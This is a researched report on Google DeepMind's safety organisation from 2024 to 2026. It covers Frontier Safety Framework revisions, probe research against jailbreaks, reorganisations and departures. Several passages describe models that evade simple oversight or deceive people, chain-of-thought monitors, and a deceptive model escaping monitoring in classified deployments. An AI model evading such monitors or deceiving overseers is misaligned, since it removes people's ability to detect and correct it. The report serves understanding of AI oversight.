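Frontier Safety was half of ASAT in 2024, but by 2026 teams across Google shared its work. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists five people as the developers of version 2, along with nine leaders and more than 30 other contributors. Flynn, King and Dragan announced version 3 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Flynn led security and privacy and King led responsibility, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

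Shah no longer followed all of this work closely. When Wiblin asked him about tests of how well Gemini 3 Pro could persuade people, he said a separate team had done them and he was not very familiar with them.

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 February 2025 | A recommended security level for each CCL; safety cases before release; a section on models that undermine human control |
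| 3 | 22 September 2025 | A CCL for harmful manipulation; safety cases for large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Tracked capability levels (TCLs) for harm that is significant but not severe; stronger recommended security against misuse |

Version 2 largely addressed the complaint that the FSF did not link test results to particular precautions. Google DeepMind now recommended level 2 on a security scale from the research organization RAND for models that could help with biological attacks or cyberattacks. It recommended level 3 for a model that greatly sped up AI research and level 4 for one that could fully automate it. A model that had reached a misuse CCL would also need a safety case, a reasoned argument that Google had reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. A governance body would have to approve the safety case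 before general release.

Version 2 also covered the risk that mattered most to ASAT, a model working against people on its own. Shah and Farquhar say Google was the first company to include such a section. The section had two levels. At the first, a model understands its situation and can evade simple oversight well enough that Google could not rule out that it would seriously undermine human control. An automated monitor would then check the model's written reasoning. At the second level, that monitor would no longer be enough, and Google DeepMind did not yet have a remedy.

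Google DeepMind first weakened these rules, then strengthened them. In version 3, it called the section "illustrative only" and set no conditions for accepting the risk. In version 3.1, it turned the first level into a TCL and dropped the second. A model that reaches the TCL now needs periodic risk assessments, which also cover high-risk uses inside Google.

Other parts became looser. Under version 2, a response plan might put deployment or further development "on hold" until Google had adequate precautions, and bodies such as Legg's AGI Safety Council would approve the plan. Neither later version contains the "on hold" sentence or names a council. Both still require an unnamed "governance function" to accept the risk before an external release. But Google can keep developing a model without the precautions needed for release, as long as it considers the model's security adequate.

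Google DeepMind recommends a new security level, 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It can still accept lower security if, for instance, that matches the security of other models with similar abilities. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, credits the company with "committing" to higher security against misuse, which is a little strong.

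Shah defended this caution about promises. Two or three years earlier, he said, people had wanted to add more writing about alignment to models' training data so that the models could help with alignment research. Researchers now preferred to remove it, partly because it might teach a misaligned model how to evade their precautions. A company that had promised to add it would now have to break its promise or do the wrong thing. Shah also said that Anthropic had used the word "commit" freely in the first version of its own policy and later softened much of the language. He trusted Google's statements more because the company was wary of making them.

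Outsiders still have to take a good deal on trust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. As Shah recalled, a main objection was that Google DeepMind gave no figures for a test important in ruling out the cyber CCL. Shah replied that the test was robust enough for that purpose but was still changing, so he did not want to publish the details yet. Readers of the report had no way to check this, though it may well be true. Shah's solution was independent auditors with good access to the company.

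Shah was also unenthusiastic about tying tests to launches. The first FSF called for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, but since version 3 Google has assessed each new frontier model for its first external release. Shah argued that companies want short launch schedules, so tests required before a launch have to be quick, and that researchers could probably do better with more time.

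### From sparse autoencoders to probes

Most of ASAT's interpretability work in 2024 was on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which describe a model's internal activity using a few features from a long list. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported an attempt to put these features to practical use.

The researchers wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. One simple method is a linear probe, which multiplies each of the numbers inside a model as it processes a prompt by a weight learned from examples, then adds up the results. A high total means the prompt is probably harmful. A probe can also use a few of a sparse autoencoder's features instead of all the raw numbers.

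There was good reason to expect the features to help. If most of the harmful prompts in the training examples are disguised as scenes from a play, a probe that uses thousands of raw numbers may learn to recognize plays and miss a harmful request disguised as a translation exercise. If one feature stood for harmful intent itself, a probe using that feature should catch both. Smith and colleagues therefore tested the probes on new kinds of jailbreak.

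The ordinary probes were nearly perfect and outperformed the sparse autoencoders. Because ordinary probes also need little compute, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Other researchers found similar problems, so the evidence against the method does not rest on one disappointing application. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried sparse autoencoders on tasks such as spotting poor-quality data, and got similar results with simpler methods. They did not rule out other uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggests a possible explanation, which is that an autoencoder may reproduce a model's activity fairly well while missing most of its features. On artificial data whose true features the researchers knew, three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but found only 7–9% of the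 features.

ASAT moved most of its interpretability effort away from sparse autoencoders, though it still released a second set of Gemma Scope tools that included them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), argued for judging research by measurable tasks connected to definite safety goals, instead of trying to understand a model completely. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's written account of the change, objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely have a foreseeable use, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before inventing them. That is a fair argument for open-ended research, but a weaker one for ASAT to keep focusing on sparse autoencoders after simpler tools had outperformed them.

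Meanwhile, the interpretability researchers helped build probes into Google's production defences against misuse. Shah and Farquhar called this a complex change because it affects many parts of the system that runs the models. They credited the FSF with getting Google to start well before it needed the defences.

### Deep Alignment

Researchers in a new area of ASAT, Deep Alignment, worked on how Google trains Gemini. ASAT had preferred conceptual approaches that it thought could work even for superintelligence. Shah and Farquhar gave three reasons for the change.

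Their main argument was that future models that could greatly speed up AI research would probably resemble current ones. They also thought that some properties of today's models might persist, such as their tendency to reason in language people can read, which comes from learning from human writing. Finally, AI might advance so quickly that Gemini models of the near future would drive AI research, and Google would then have to align those models.

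The last reason is the most straightforward because it does not depend on one model resembling another. However, it assumes very short timelines, which Shah doubted. In the interview, he thought it might take about a decade for AI to even barely match human AI researchers.

He also said that the success of alignment methods on current systems was not much evidence about the problems that had first worried him, which arise when an AI makes arguments that people struggle to follow. Current systems were not capable enough to do that. This is compatible with the case for Deep Alignment because the two claims concern different systems. Today's Gemini may resemble a model that can do AI research, and that model may resemble its successor, but a superintelligence several generations later may not be much like today's Gemini. ASAT would therefore have to keep checking whether its methods still worked.

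Deep Alignment's researchers look for projects likely to help with future systems, then work with Gemini teams to put the results into production. They have studied how different parts of post-training, especially supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), affect Gemini's safety. They have also looked at why simply filtering the fine-tuning data often fails to give a model the desired safety properties, and whether training on synthetic documents can give it good principles.

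### Why one change to Gemini disturbs others

In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025 and published in June 2026, Shah blamed the slow pace of safety work in production on the hundred or so requirements that Gemini's single set of weights has to satisfy. As a hypothetical example, if a change meant to help the model meet one requirement had an independent 1% chance of breaking each of the other 99, it would leave them all intact only about 37% of the time (0.99⁹⁹).

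Adding training examples is one of the easier changes to make, but the examples can make the model worse at something unrelated, in which case the team cannot use them. Changes that involve both the model's internal activity and the software around it are harder because several teams have to cooperate.

According to Shah, Google DeepMind can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time. He thought the company cared about safety, but that outsiders would predict its behaviour better if they treated it as apathetic. He suggested that anyone with a good idea explain exactly what the company needs to do and why this will not harm anything else.

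This also changed whom ASAT wanted to hire. Shah said the team had plenty of ideas but more trouble putting them into practice. It increasingly needed people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", and fewer who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. That meant more software engineering, though ASAT still needed research judgement to build good tests. Outside ASAT, Google DeepMind's security team was hiring engineers to limit what a misaligned AI could do. ASAT and Google's security teams built monitoring into AI agents used inside the company.

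### Whether product work absorbed the research

By July 2026, product work had taken up some of ASAT's attention, as a sceptic of the 2024 consolidation might have feared. The team was working on Gemini's training, wanted more people who could build things into products, and had turned away from some of its conceptual research.

Dragan's job had moved in the same direction. Shah said in the interview that she had started as head of safety and now co-led Gemini post-training. He thought this gave her significant influence, and it presumably made it easier for ASAT to get its methods into Gemini. But she was also the person Shah would go to with a warning about a launch, and she now shared responsibility for an important stage in preparing the model.

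Still, "absorbed" is probably too strong. An ASAT member had objected in 2024 to concentrating on current models, but only for as long as those models were weak. ASAT also continued research that had no obvious immediate use in Gemini. Most of the effort on amplified oversight still went into experiments with debate, and other researchers proved that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of the world. However, Shah and Farquhar were describing their own team, and they did not say how many people had moved to work on Gemini.

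Working through the Gemini teams may also affect which ideas ASAT pursues. Shah advised outside researchers to check how much computing power and delay a proposal would add, and ASAT's own researchers presumably face the same constraints. A small dataset that makes Gemini slightly more honest has a good chance of being adopted, but a method that makes Gemini much safer but twice as slow probably does not, at least until the danger is obvious. Researchers who want Google to use their work may therefore stop proposing such methods.

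## New leadership and the removal of the responsibility team in 2026

Google DeepMind changed leaders on 5 August 2026, weeks after ASAT had described its move towards production. Demis Hassabis handed over the daily running of the lab and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took charge as senior vice-president and reports to Sundar Pichai.

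In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis described the change to staff in cheerful terms. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that he wanted time to think about the big picture and influence what came next. Journalists focused more on Google's problems. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, which some company sources blamed partly on low morale. The headline of Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, gave a similar explanation.

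Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the same day with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that a Google spokesperson denied the two moves were connected. It also quoted Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription company. He thought Google needed to catch up on coding, while Hassabis cared more about other research that mattered less to short-term competition. If Shipper was right, the change had more to do with commercial priorities than with safety.

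### Kavukcuoglu's duties

Pichai listed three duties for Kavukcuoglu: Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. He did not mention safety, nor had Hassabis in his note on the 2023 merger.

Kavukcuoglu runs the whole lab, so ASAT and Gemini Safety are presumably under him despite the omission, perhaps as parts of frontier research and model development respectively. In his own memo, which Axios quoted, he told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed. But his "primary focus" was a clear path to delivering the Gemini roadmap, and he wanted the lab to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

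Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to a responsibility update by Google (2026). ASAT could only advise, as Shah had explained. If a test gives an early warning about a Gemini model that is already three months late, the head of the lab now has to weigh that warning against the schedule he has called his main concern.

Hassabis would have faced much the same pressure. He also wrote that Kavukcuoglu and the other leads had been in charge of the Gemini models "for a while", so less may change in practice than the new titles suggest. Hassabis will still advise the lab's leaders, and a worried researcher could presumably go to him. But neither he nor Pichai mentioned whether the chair can stop a release.

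### The responsibility team's move to global affairs

Three weeks after the leadership change, Erin Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google was about to move its AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind and into the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Woo had seen an internal email announcing the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September, as part of a wider reorganization. Both articles appeared in late August, so they describe the plan and people's fears about it but not its effects.

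According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a longer summary of Woo's report, the team tested models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects.

This team was not Dragan's organization, and none of the three articles mentions her, ASAT or Gemini Safety, though some of the testing sounds similar. In August 2024, Frontier Safety was responsible for testing for dangerous capabilities, and its framework covered biological threats. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), an advertisement posted on 14 August, listed the work of ASAT's subteams, including alignment, interpretability, control of AI agents, debate and tools for safety research, but did not mention tests for biological or chemical misuse.

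The responsibility team may therefore have taken over tests that Frontier Safety used to run, or the two groups may have divided the work all along. If the team took them over, some work that began inside Dragan's organization has now left the lab. No public source records who ran which tests between 2024 and 2026.

Members of the responsibility team worried that they would see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, and so would not know the right research questions to ask. Their testing could get worse even if they kept the formal right to test every model. For example, developers might be turning a chatbot into an agent that can search scientific databases and plan laboratory work over several days. Testers who heard about this early could build a test for it. If they knew only about the chatbot, they might ask it single questions about pathogens, find the answers harmless, and miss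 what the agent could do.

They also worried about the team's independence, where the case is less one-sided. Leaving the lab could make the team more independent of the people who want to release the models, but its new division has its own interests. If the team found that a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier while lobbyists in the same division were telling legislators that chatbots need no new rules, the finding would be awkward for the team's own management.

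Some staff were alarmed enough to ask for transfers to research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, and the company refused. Blueprint for Free Speech does not say how many requests there were or why Google refused them.

Google replied that many of its teams work on safety, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would help them inform the safety of its models and products. That may be true, but the staff were worried about their distance from Gemini's developers, not from other responsibility teams.

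In April 2024 Pichai had moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams the other way, into Google DeepMind, so that they would be closer to the models. Some of the same people may have moved both times, though Google has not published the team's history. Google already saw advantages in both arrangements in 2024, when it was also putting other responsibility staff in its central Trust and Safety team, so the two decisions do not flatly contradict each other. But it has not publicly explained why closeness to the models matters less now than it did then. A guarantee of early access to new models would answer part of the objection, but Google did not mention one in its quoted reply.

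### Who holds the posts of August 2024

One of the five people named as leaders or sponsor in ASAT's 2024 summary has certainly left Google. The evidence about the others varies a good deal.

| Person | Role in August 2024 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Anca Dragan | Head of the organization; one of ASAT's leaders | Co-leading Gemini post-training, by Shah's account of December 2025; position since August 2026 unconfirmed |
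| Rohin Shah | One of ASAT's leaders | Leader of ASAT in July 2026 |
| Allan Dafoe | One of ASAT's leaders | Unconfirmed for 2026 |
| Dave Orr | One of ASAT's leaders | Safeguards lead at Anthropic |
| Shane Legg | ASAT's executive sponsor | Chief AGI Scientist in July 2026; sponsorship unconfirmed |

On his forum profile, Orr describes himself as Anthropic's Safeguards lead, "formerly GDM safety work", but does not say when he moved. Stanford Law School's *David Orr* gives his old title as Director of Engineering for AI Safety and Alignment, which suggests that he led engineering for the whole organization, not only for ASAT.

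In *Select Recorded Talks*, Dafoe gave his title on 16 July 2024 as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance. He oversaw dangerous-capability tests, risk assessment, precautions, strategy and policy. This makes it more likely that he ran the Frontier Safety half of ASAT in 2024, but it doesn't establish who managed each person. An undated Oxford Martin School biography gives the same title, but there is no dated first-hand evidence of his position in 2026. Such evidence would be particularly useful because his 2024 duties overlap with those of the team that Google moved.

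Dragan's position is harder to establish. An undated profile by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, lists her as Director, AI Safety and Alignment, at Google DeepMind. Shah did not say whether she gave up that job when she began co-leading post-training. No first-hand source dated after 5 August 2026 confirms that she still holds either post.

It is also uncertain whether the organization still exists under its 2024 name. Shah and Farquhar did not mention Dragan or a wider organization when they introduced their team, ASAT, in July 2026, but they had no particular need to. Google was still advertising for recruits to ASAT itself, under that name, in August, nine days after the leadership change.

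Another Google DeepMind advertisement, *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety*, listed the job in a team called Post-Training & Alignment, with applications due by 6 March 2026. The manager would oversee both the delivery of safety training data for Gemini and long-term research in AGI safety and alignment. ASAT may have become part of a larger post-training group, which would fit Dragan's move into post-training. But Post-Training & Alignment is a team of programme managers, who may be grouped differently from the researchers whose projects they run.

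### Alex Turner's resignation

Alex Turner, who had worked on activation steering in ASAT, left over a contract between Google and the Pentagon. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes how he tried to prevent it. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop contract terms that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Turner expected Google to accept a contract without such limits. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean and persuaded Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic.

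Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Under the proposal, a review body would advise Google's leaders on each contract. The leaders could overrule its advice, but Google would have to disclose that to its AI staff in a yearly report. On 1 April he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, they never gave him an assessment. News of the signed contract came out on 27 April.

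OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to terms similar to Google's, and only Anthropic had refused, according to Fortune (2026). Turner thought the restrictions in Google's contract were even weaker than OpenAI's, because they stated what the military "should not" do but were not binding.

Turner believed the contract also increased existential risk. One of the best ways to detect that an AI is deceiving people is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He expected any credible safety case for Google's models to rely heavily on this. But a classified system has to be isolated from Google's ordinary cloud, so Google's monitors could not read the reasoning there. Unless the military trained its own monitors, a deceptive model would have little supervision and possibly access to powerful people and infrastructure.

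Turner identifies a real gap, since tests before release cannot replace monitoring during use. But his argument depends on some guesswork. He used the security rules for classified work to infer how Google would install Gemini, and he hoped the military would develop the expertise to monitor it. The danger also depends on Google supplying a model capable of serious deception.

Turner and Hassabis disagreed in part about how to hold a company to its principles. As Turner reported it, Hassabis doubted that a governance board would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch", and put more faith in mutual trust and a seat at the table. Turner replied that a person at the table would face the same pressure, with less transparency and worse incentives. He acknowledged that Google's ethics review had apparently led the company to stop bidding for a drone contract. Four months after receiving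 Turner's proposal, Hassabis gave up operational control of the lab, which illustrates a weakness of relying on one trusted person, who may not stay in charge.

Military contracts were outside ASAT's remit, and Turner wrote the proposal on his own time, so his failure does not show that Google would ignore a warning from ASAT about a dangerous model. He knew of only one other person who had left over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security. Turner had been thinking about leaving since February and thought he would have stayed a few more months if not for the contract. He noted that no public information connected Dean's exit in August with the contract.

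### Hiring and losses across the lab

In 2026, Google DeepMind still hired more researchers and engineers than it lost, but by a much smaller margin than in 2023. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information. About 12 people joined for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, compared with about two in the third quarter of 2026.

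| Company | Joiners per leaver | Annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | About 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |

OpenAI and Anthropic started much smaller, which makes fast percentage growth easier. ASAT grew faster than 27% a year in 2023 and 2024, so its share of the research staff may have increased, although 27% is an average that could include faster growth early on.

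Zeki also reported a "net loss" of expertise in language and multimodal models, but the number of specialists in these areas may not have fallen. They made up 19.2% of the people who left over 12 months and 15.6% of those who joined. If 100 people left and 200 joined, about 19 specialists would have left and 31 arrived, so the lab would have more of them than before. Their number would fall only if fewer than about 1.23 people joined for each person who left (19.2 ÷ 15.6).

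Of the people who left Google DeepMind in those 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former staff told Nolan that the reasons included money, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Some researchers also felt that work on Gemini was displacing the open-ended science they had joined to do.

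Zeki gave no separate figure for safety staff. Its count also excludes managers, so it may well have missed Orr's move. The lab-wide numbers therefore cannot show whether ASAT or Gemini Safety was shrinking.

Publication rules may have affected safety researchers more directly. Nolan recounted an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month delay for some generative AI papers. The rules made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in products, as safety research often does. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

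Nicholas Carlini, an expert on attacks against machine learning systems, had left for Anthropic a month before that report. Willison (2025), in *5th March 2025*, attributes his departure partly to friction over publishing his research. Shah excluded Carlini's field when he counted ASAT's staff, so the departure would not have appeared in that team's headcount.
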